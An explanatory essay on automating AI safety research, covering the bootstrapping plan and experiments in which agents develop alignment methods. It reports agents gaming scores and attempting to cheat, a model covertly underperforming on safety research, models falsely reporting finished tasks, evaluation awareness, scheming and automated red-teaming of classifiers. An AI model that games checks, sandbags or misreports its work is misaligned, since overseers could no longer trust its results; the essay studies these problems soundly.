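# When and how to automate AI safety research: speedups, delays, overheads and the case for building tools now

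## What automating safety research means

AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting or limiting harm when they do not. Alignment research is the part that concerns what a system aims at. Safety researchers work at the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at government institutes, universities and non-profits. In the companies, they work alongside capabilities researchers, who try to make AI systems more capable or cheaper to run.

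Automating safety research means giving some or all of that work to agents. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. While a chatbot might only answer a question about a failed experiment, an agent can read the error log, change the code and rerun the experiment, as many times as needed. Agents already do some safety research, and several laboratories plan to give them much more of it.

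### What researchers do and what agents can take over

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model behaves better when it can tell that people are testing it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, points out in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that a model that recognises a test might fake good behaviour or deliberately underperform. He wants researchers to deal with that problem before they run other tests. The researcher has to choose this question over many others and then design a test, perhaps with pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether they look like a test or like ordinary use. Someone writes the code, runs the scenarios thousands of times and reads a sample of the transcripts. If the model behaved worse in the ordinary-looking scenarios, someone has to work out whether it noticed the intended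 difference or some accident of wording. Finally, somebody decides how far to trust the answer and whether a decision to release the model can rest on it.

Agents do best in the middle stages of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's researchers' coding agents into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in all six between January and August 2026. Code for experiments and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing, while technical help and monitoring of training runs also rose noticeably. High-level planning remained a minimal share. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and they often step in while agents work. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half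 needed at least one human intervention.

Agents' performance is uneven even within engineering. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI figures from November showing that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. These figures cover OpenAI's whole research organisation. Safety research uses much the same engineering, so they are a fair guide to how well agents can code and run experiments for it, but a poorer guide to how well they can do the rest of the work.

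*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) sorts alignment tasks by how readily AI can take them over. Work to a clear specification is the easiest, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model or coding up a method from a paper. Open-ended technical work is harder, such as designing a new test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Formalization, Africa's term for turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to study, is harder still. For example, many researchers worry about "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, but before anyone can test for it, somebody has to define it well enough to be confident that the test measures only that. Africa expects AI to take over strategic judgement last, such as deciding which research directions deserve years of effort.

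Africa attributes the ordering to five properties of a task: how easily someone can check the result, how well people can specify the task, how quickly feedback comes, how much training data exists, and how many fields of knowledge the task combines. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all the specified work within six to twelve months. For formalization, Africa expected AI only to roughly double human productivity as a sparring partner, with no leap within eighteen months.

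OpenAI's November figures make the forecast for specified work look somewhat early, although that forecast's window runs to March 2027 and not all of OpenAI's tasks were well specified. The forecast for formalization is harder to check. Africa looked for measurements of that skill and called the evidence thin, so the forecast rests mainly on the impressions of people in the field.

### Pipeline automation and research automation

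Hobbhahn names two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, AI runs a process that people designed, such as generating and grading safety tests. In research automation, AI does the research itself, including choosing ideas and interpreting results.

Red-teaming is a good example of a pipeline. A red team attacks a model to find requests that get past its safeguards. Hobbhahn described how laboratories could automate this in stages. They would begin with a known procedure in which one language model writes attacks on another, then improve the prompts and increase the scale. Next, they would add what human experts know about attacking models. Later, thousands of agents would attack the model around the clock and learn its weaknesses, while people still devised the methods. The agents would invent new kinds of attack only at the last stage, when the pipeline has begun to turn into research.

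Some of this has since happened. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with outsiders who had taken part in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding holes, between April and September 2026. The targets were classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. The result is strong partly because the task suits an automated pipeline well, since people had already decided what the attacker should try to extract and which defenses it would face.

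Hobbhahn's clearest example of research automation comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers there commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret. An agent might start with work that is mostly execution, such as swapping one mathematical function in the autoencoder for another and measuring the effect. A more able agent might propose a new way of labelling the pieces and compare it rigorously with the old one. The most ambitious step would be to devise an entirely new approach to understanding models. Hobbhahn expected this to be very hard to automate, in part because interpretability researchers have struggled for years to agree on how to judge a new approach.

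In April 2025 Hobbhahn thought many safety pipelines were ready for automation, but he was much more sceptical about automating research. He pictured agents improving at research in stages. They would first manage well-scoped half-hour projects, with mostly useless ideas of their own, then four-hour projects with ideas of uneven quality, and eventually months-long projects with ideas as good as a top researcher's.

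The line between the two has since blurred. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose their own training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Choosing a method is research by Hobbhahn's definition, but the agents didn't have to decide what to measure, because public benchmarks already existed to score the result.

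### The bootstrapping plan

Laboratories want to automate safety research partly to save labour. Their larger hope is to stay in control of systems much more capable than people by having each generation of AI help align the next.

In the plan for automating safety research, a laboratory starts with a model about as good at research as a strong human researcher. People can still monitor a model at that level and check a good part of its work. The laboratory runs thousands of copies in parallel on alignment research to develop better training methods, tests and ways of examining the inside of models. It applies the results to a slightly stronger successor and satisfies itself that the successor behaves as intended. The successor then joins the research, does it better and faster, and helps to align the next model. People never have to work out unaided how to align a system far more capable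 than they are.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues for this route by comparing it with a "humans-only path" to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A safe automated researcher is no harder to build than a safe superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the researcher, and would then have its help with the rest. The researcher may also be all that people can build alone. Carlsmith adds that once it exists, people can keep evaluating its work and intervene when they find a problem.

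Speed also matters to the argument. In a companion essay, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI labour makes AI more capable and one in which it makes AI safer. If only the capability loop starts, while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, he expects AI systems to exceed people's ability to control them unless developers hold back a great deal.

The plan to automate alignment research depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that checking alignment research is easier than producing it, and the second is that a model can be useful for this research before it is dangerous. OpenAI stated the first assumption in an early version of the plan, *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), and expected its researchers to move from doing the work towards reviewing it. In the same document, OpenAI conceded that the second assumption might fail, since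 the least capable models that can help "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned".

The plan to automate safety research predates the AI agents that could carry it out. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, published it on 29 March 2022 as "A minimal viable product for alignment" on the personal blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike's equivalent was an AI system just capable and well-behaved enough to speed up the alignment of stronger ones.

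*Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, July 2023) announced a team with the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to develop a training method that still worked on tasks too hard for people to judge, check the resulting model for problematic behaviour, and then test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power.

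The plan continued after the team ended. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, can also be an automated alignment researcher, but admitted that it does not yet know how to take AI self-improvement all the way safely. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic notes that models now contribute to building their successors and asks whether they could also help align themselves. By August, Anthropic regarded the experiments by Chen and colleagues as an early sign that agents could soon do part of its models' alignment training, and it intends to try this on models closer to those it sells.

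Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call the approach "a leading proposal" in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), but they argue that it could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments even if no agent sabotages anything. Others reject it outright. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, think that alignment first needs radical progress from people with enhanced abilities, as Carlsmith understands their view.

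### Building tooling now or waiting

Anyone who accepts even part of the plan has to decide when to build tooling, meaning the software, data, test environments and working practices that let agents do research. People can build it today and give up the safety research they would otherwise have done, or they can do that research now and leave the tooling until later models make it easy to build.

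Hobbhahn wants people to build tools now, and monitoring is one example. Laboratories use some models to watch others for misbehaviour. Before a new model arrives, a laboratory can prepare tests of whether it would make a suitable monitor, including whether it hides its abilities or would collude with the model it watches. The laboratory then runs the tests on the day the model arrives and, if it passes, starts using it as a monitor immediately.

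But Hobbhahn also expects AI systems as good as the best human safety researchers to make almost all such preparation obsolete. He calls this being "bitter-lessoned", after the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general AI methods using more computing power tend to outperform hand-built ones. He thinks the effort provides a head start of months or years, during which each system can help secure the next without delay.

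Whether a head start is worthwhile depends on three quantities. Speedup is the time a body of research would take without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Integration delay is the time between a model becoming able to do a kind of work and an organisation using it for that work. Safety overhead, which some writers call a "safety tax", is the time, computing power or capability that an organisation gives up to keep its AI researchers safe and check their work.

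A hypothetical example shows how speedup, delay and overhead interact. Suppose a new model lets a team work four times as fast, and a stronger model replaces it after twelve months. With no delay or overhead, the team does four effective years of research in that time, where an effective year is the amount of research people would do in one year without AI. Now suppose precautions cut the speedup from four to three, and the team works at its unaided pace for the first three months while it learns to use the model. It does 3 months' worth of work in those three months and 27 in the remaining nine, for a total of two and a half effective years.

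Tooling that shortened the delay to one month would raise the total from 30 months' worth of work to 34, so it is worth building if that takes the team less than four months of unaided work. If the speedup after precautions were one and a half, the same tooling would gain only one month. Most of the gain from preparing would also disappear if the new model could build the tooling itself within its first few weeks, because the delay would then shrink anyway.

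## Agents on safety problems whose results can be scored

The clearest evidence that agents can do safety research comes from outcome-gradable problems, where a fixed test can score any proposed solution. One example is making a model less willing to help with dangerous requests, because a researcher can give the model the same few hundred requests before and after a change and count how often it helps. Whether those requests resemble the ones attackers will send is not outcome-gradable, because no fixed test can settle it. When a problem can be scored, an agent can try an idea, see the result and try another, hundreds of times, without waiting for a person to read its work.

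### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and their feedback will then contain mistakes they can't see. Researchers imitate this situation by using a small model as the human teacher and a larger, more capable model as the student. The teacher labels examples and gets some of them wrong, and the researcher has to train the student without any correct labels. A student that copies its teacher also learns the mistakes, so the researcher looks for a training method that makes the student perform as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

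The measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Each term is a score on test questions kept out of training, and the fully supervised student is the same large model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the fully supervised student gets 80%. A student that reaches 75% with only the teacher's labels recovers 15 points of the 20-point gap, for a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its teacher, and a negative PGR means it does worse.

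Wen and colleagues used two open Qwen models, with half a billion and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both are small by current standards, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

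Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then tried the same problem. Each worked in its own isolated environment, with ordinary training code, the researchers' versions of the earlier methods, a forum for sharing findings and a remote server that scored its answers. The researchers removed the correct labels from these environments. They gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets, but didn't tell it how to proceed. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

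Most of the agents' ideas were simple. One method estimated how error-prone the teacher was on different examples, combined that estimate with the large model's own predictions to correct the labels, and trained on the result, for a PGR of 0.78. Another trained first on the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. A stranger method, which scored 0.75, kept only the examples whose labels fitted patterns in the large model's internal activity. Agents often succeeded in directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. The researchers also spent far less time understanding and verifying the solutions than they would have needed to devise them. The bootstrapping plan depends on this time saving, although in this case much of the checking had already been done through scoring.

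The comparison between 0.97 and 0.23 overstates the agents' advantage. The two researchers were tuning published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If both people worked eight hours on each of the seven days, they put in 112 hours against the agents' 800. The agents could also submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, so the test questions gradually became data to fit. Wen and colleagues concede that the questions served more to choose between methods than to measure their final performance. It matters more whether the methods work on data that wasn't used to find them.

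### How well the methods carried over

The researchers applied two of the agents' leading methods from the chat task to two new tasks, judging the correctness of mathematics solutions and of computer programs. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still about double the score of the human-tuned methods. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on guesses the large model made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

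The result on small models has not yet been reproduced on a commercial one. The team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the one that had scored 0.78. Sonnet 4's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured those preferences too crudely, and they tried only one idea, so the trial doesn't rule out that the agents' methods can help large models.

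The agents also gamed the score. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of the ways they did this, and when the team blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The agents found so many shortcuts on the mathematics and code tasks that the researchers stopped using those tasks for the search and kept them only for testing transfer. Testing a method on somewhat harder or different questions of the same kind, a common safeguard, did not expose these shortcuts because they worked on the new questions too. The researchers therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

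In early runs, Wen and colleagues gave the agents a fixed workflow: propose ideas, plan, write code, run a quick check, train in full, analyse and repeat. The agents did better without it. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, the workflow made them go straight to full training, while agents without it first ran a small experiment to test the assumption. Agents also did much worse with a long list of specific ideas that Claude had prepared in advance than with vague directions.

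Some tooling did help. Agents made better use of one another's findings when they could browse local copies than when they had to search a remote database. Giving agents different starting points also helped. Without them, the agents converged on a few similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human figure, instead of more than four times. The lessons about workflows and shared findings come from development runs that the team didn't repeat at full scale, so they are only weak evidence about how long scaffolding in general stays useful.

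### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

An overlapping team designed its August 2026 study of ten kinds of misbehaviour to avoid some of these problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) scored every method on three to five benchmarks at once. The current title is more cautious than the original, which included the phrase "reliably mitigate alignment failures" without specifying which ones.

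Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, so an agent couldn't do well by excelling on a single benchmark and neglecting the others. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would get 40%, compared with 57% from an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one of the three would get zero.

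In each run, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on one kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and described its first choice in a short paper. It had to write the paper before seeing any results from that method and couldn't revise it later, so it couldn't make up a rationale afterwards. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or took training examples from a more capable model. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, submitted it for scoring and posted the outcome for the others to build on. It started the next round afresh, keeping only a file of notes on what it had tried.

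The agents submitted answers in the April experiment, but in August they submitted a trained model, which a separate evaluator tested on the benchmark questions. The agents could not read those questions and received only overall scores. Another monitor later checked the agents' transcripts and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat. One of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. But as Chen and colleagues point out, these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might miss more cheating by an agent that was.

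The agents made progress on all ten kinds of misbehaviour, but the amount varied widely. The table gives Chen and colleagues' figures for the share of the gap that the winning methods closed.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
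| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
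| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

The target models were small (two to seven billion parameters), and for each failure the researchers chose a model with plenty of room to improve.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods in three further ways. They kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. They applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. They also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model improvises a conversation meant to draw out bad behaviour and a judge model rates the result. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. The Petri results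 are the least affected by selection, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which leading methods to audit and to try on larger models.

The audits also suggest that the benchmark scores overstate the improvement. Petri's judge marks each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10, and on deception the untrained model averaged 7.5. The winning method, which had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, brought that down to 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to a perfect mark. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did just as well, at 5.4. On prompt injection, the winning method improved the mark by 6.6 points and a mid-leaderboard method improved it by 6.2. The benchmark and audit scales aren't equivalent, since the judge marks the worst moment of each conversation, and Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure. Even so, in both cases most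 of the later benchmark gains made little difference to behaviour in the audit.

The methods also had side effects. The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but the samples were so small that a model could lose about 11 points on one of these tests and still pass. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The method that closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking also lowered its model's score in grade-school mathematics by 10 points.

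Another trial comes close to the bootstrapping plan. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

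The result is striking for so little data, but the two figures don't mean that Sonnet 5 nearly reproduced Anthropic's training. The early version had already received some training on alignment-related data. The agent was also working directly to improve results on the audit that produced the 65%, and that audit covers only the ten failures, while Anthropic's training has to deal with many others.

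### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from people for seven of the ten failures. They recruited 28 researchers through the data company Surge AI. Each researcher had at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures, and they averaged 2.5 years of experience. Each had up to eight hours to write up a training method under the same rules as the agents, and a second expert reviewed every submission. The team then implemented the resulting 30 ideas and scored them with the same evaluator.

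The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. On sycophancy, they closed 26%, compared with 12%. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the graphics processor, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

However, the people never saw a score, while the agents had dozens or hundreds of rounds to adjust their methods. Training methods usually need several. The scoring added to the people's disadvantage, because a method got zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark or damaged general ability too much. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. A researcher with access to the evaluator might have fixed some of them in an afternoon.

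Chance also favoured the agents, because their result on each failure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people submitted only one to seven ideas per failure. If 150 methods were all equally good and random error typically moved each score up or down by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. An error of that size couldn't account for the difference on jailbreaks, but it would be a large part of the difference on sycophancy.

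The most quoted figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all the ideas that six people submitted. When Anthropic compared the agents' best method with the best human idea, the agents were ahead by only about a fifth.

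Chen and colleagues reasonably take the exercise as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine what the agents find. They don't treat it as a direct comparison of agents and people, which would require giving experienced researchers the same evaluator, the same computing power and several days to iterate.

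The team also tested whether human ideas would help the agents. It ran 30 searches that each started from one of the researchers' proposals and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. But the agents in both groups had read the same survey of published work, so all of them were already drawing on human ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed built on a single published technique. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea shared a core mechanism, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

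These results suggest that agents are very good at refining known methods, but they are weaker evidence on whether agents can invent new ones. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that a judge model rated surprising, the benchmark scores were as good or better. But in the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

### A search for probe designs at Google DeepMind

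In a case from Google DeepMind, people did have time to refine their own work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) designed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as the model processes a request, which takes far less compute than running a second language model on every request. Probes trained on short requests tended to fail on very long ones, where they can miss a harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless words.

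The researchers devised several new designs by hand and also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best versions serve as examples for the next round. AlphaEvolve started from a standard design and tried about 2,500 variants. It closed roughly half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible performance. The weighted error rate fell from 3.5% to 2.5%, about the same as for the best human designs (the difference was not statistically significant). AlphaEvolve also independently found the main idea behind some of the human designs, which is to judge a request by its most suspicious part instead of averaging over the whole.

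AlphaEvolve's draw against people who could iterate is probably a better guide to the value of automated search than the Anthropic comparisons, but it may understate what agents can do, because AlphaEvolve has less freedom than an agent that plans its own experiments. This kind of evolutionary search may drop an idea because it scored badly, whereas an agent can read the training records, find the fault and try again, as Wen and colleagues argue.

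The search also took a good deal of human work. Kramár and colleagues describe a cycle of designing a test environment, running a small search, working out why measures not included in the score lagged behind it, and running a larger search. Some of the apparent progress was noise in the scoring. They recommend such systems for safety problems that people can express as one or a few numbers.

### What a score leaves to people

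In each of these experiments, people chose what to measure before the agents began, and that choice largely determined what the agents found. Chen and colleagues showed this by giving one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection instead of several. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others for the same failure, it closed only 2% of the gap on one and made results 12% worse on the other. A researcher with only the first benchmark would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

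In longer runs on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, twelve agents worked on each model for a week to improve ten aspects of safety at once. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the submission with the highest safety score got 48 out of 100, but it had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best submission without this fault got 22. Chen and colleagues had expected agents to discover that refusing more requests is the easiest way to look safe, and had set up a check to reject such submissions.

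This kind of foresight is also part of safety research, and the experiments don't measure whether agents have it. The costs per agent-hour also exclude the human work behind the tests. For the ten-failure study, people read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark before accepting it, and Wen and colleagues worked hard to remove patterns that agents could exploit. Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from thinking of ideas to evaluating them. If so, agents could do the scored part of a project very cheaply, but the project would still be held up until people had designed the tests.

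Some failures may also remain hard to score for a long time. New or very rare misbehaviour has no benchmark, and it might become dangerous only in a more capable model. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each trial far slower than the half-hour training runs in the August study. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment research could then improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. They also haven't tested whether their improvements last after a model has extensive further training on other tasks.

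The experiments show that agents can already do useful safety research when they have a trustworthy score and can run trials cheaply. The experiments don't show how much of the field meets those conditions. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and says the result doesn't make its models "general-purpose alignment scientists".

Wen and colleagues hope that work on scored problems will eventually help with problems that can't be scored. Better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to judge work that has no clear measure of success, such as a research plan. These methods would need to work on large models and fuzzy tasks, but the one trial on a commercial model produced no clear gain. Until such a method exists, work that can't be scored depends on human judgement, which Bowkis and colleagues expect to miss the most important errors.

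## Safety questions whose answers cannot be scored

Safety research ranges from work that a computer can check to work on which experts disagree for years. Bowkis and colleagues describe this range with two terms from Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

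Some fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks without clear criteria of success, are still easy to supervise. Few people could write exact rules for telling whether a photograph contains a bus, but almost everyone gets it right, so a developer can train a model on their answers. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement on them is systematically flawed. A model that learns such a task from human approval learns the flaws too, and asking more people doesn't help much because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

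Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they ask whether a measurement improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether the interpretation fits the other data and what it predicts. Biologists and physicists have a good record of settling such questions, because they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. Conceptual researchers can do neither in time to help, so they have to think and argue, as philosophers do, and their disagreements tend to last. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions.

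### From tuning a detector to approving a model

Tuning a detector is at the crisp end. Google DeepMind, for instance, could rank its probe designs by their error rates.

Interpreting a test for deception is fuzzier. Suppose a model lies in only 2% of the test scenarios. It may be honest, or it may have recognised the scenarios as artificial. Researchers can run more experiments, so Carlsmith would call this normal science, but the experiments may not settle the matter. During behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. A judge model flagged 43% of the transcripts as cases where Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic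 gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to discount a good result.

Modelling a threat means working out how a future system might cause harm, for example by learning to influence its own training so that its aims survive. Researchers can look for early signs in existing models, but they can't observe what a much more capable model would try, so they mostly have to rely on argument. Carlsmith notes that some once-theoretical threats, including deceptive alignment, have become testable as models improved. But a test only helps if it becomes possible before someone has to rely on the answer.

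To judge whether a model is safe to deploy, somebody has to decide whether the detector's error rate, the deception results and the list of threats together justify a release. Carlsmith considers this judgement at least partly conceptual. It is also very hard to supervise, because nobody can find out whether it was right without taking the risk it was supposed to assess.

### How convincing research could mislead

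Bowkis and colleagues apply these distinctions to the bootstrapping plan, in which each generation of agents does the research needed to trust the next. At every step, the research has to produce what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The risk has to be low and the estimate calibrated, which means that about one in a hundred of the models given a 1% chance of scheming should turn out to be schemers.

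Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the agents doing the research don't sabotage it. This assumption favors the plan, since Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that one leading model has already done something similar.

Alignment cannot be measured directly, because a laboratory would have to give a capable model the opportunity to cause serious harm and see whether it did. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of internal activity, and then have to decide what the results imply about the model in use. A method might find every hidden goal that researchers plant in a small model and still miss a goal that a larger model acquired in ordinary training. Researchers could therefore run an experiment correctly and still draw a badly wrong conclusion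 from it.

An assessment also has to combine many pieces of evidence, and it can do this wrongly even if each piece is sound. Suppose a laboratory has three tests for scheming, and each misses a scheming model 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But if every miss comes from one shared flaw, such as scenarios that the model recognises as artificial, all three fail together 10% of the time, and the laboratory learns no more from three tests than from one.

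Suppose that before testing, the laboratory put the chance that the model is scheming at 20%, and that a model that isn't scheming always passes. After three passes, the chance that the model is scheming is about 1 in 4,000 if the tests fail independently, but about 1 in 41 if they share the flaw.

Even a small overlap in the tests' failures can greatly raise the chance of missing a schemer. If the shared flaw defeats all three tests 1% of the time, and independent faults account for the rest of each test's 10% miss rate, the three together miss a schemer about 1.1% of the time, about eleven times the rate for independent tests. Adding more tests of the same kind barely helps, because the shared flaw keeps the combined miss rate from falling below 1%.

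Bowkis and colleagues point out that comparing tests two at a time can miss overlap in their failures. For example, suppose each of three tests misses a schemer 10% of the time, and each pair misses one together 1% of the time, as independent tests would. If those joint misses always occur in the same cases, all three tests fail together 1% of the time instead of 0.1%.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten could be unsound. An assessor could avoid the problem by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them, and that might be another agent.

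Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-made research are likely to be harder to spot. The most worrying is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes the mistakes reviewers catch, so over time the remaining errors could become concentrated where people are least likely to notice them.

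Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being watched. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never think to look for it. Copies of one agent share their weights and training, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide than those of people with different backgrounds. Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the links between studies become harder to trace. A method for aligning a system far more capable than people might depend on arguments that no person can follow.

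The last premise is that a laboratory may deploy a model before anyone finds the mistake. In most sciences, a mistake can go uncorrected for a while without doing much harm. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a laboratory to deploy a dangerous model, and the first clear sign of the error might be a catastrophe.

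The premise about mistakes that people can't spot has the least direct evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents often misbehave when a task is too hard, but the developers caught the misbehavior. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. A laboratory can also read the full record of an agent's actions, which it can't do with a human colleague. The argument about correlated evidence is stronger, because it follows from basic probability and applies even if every individual study is sound.

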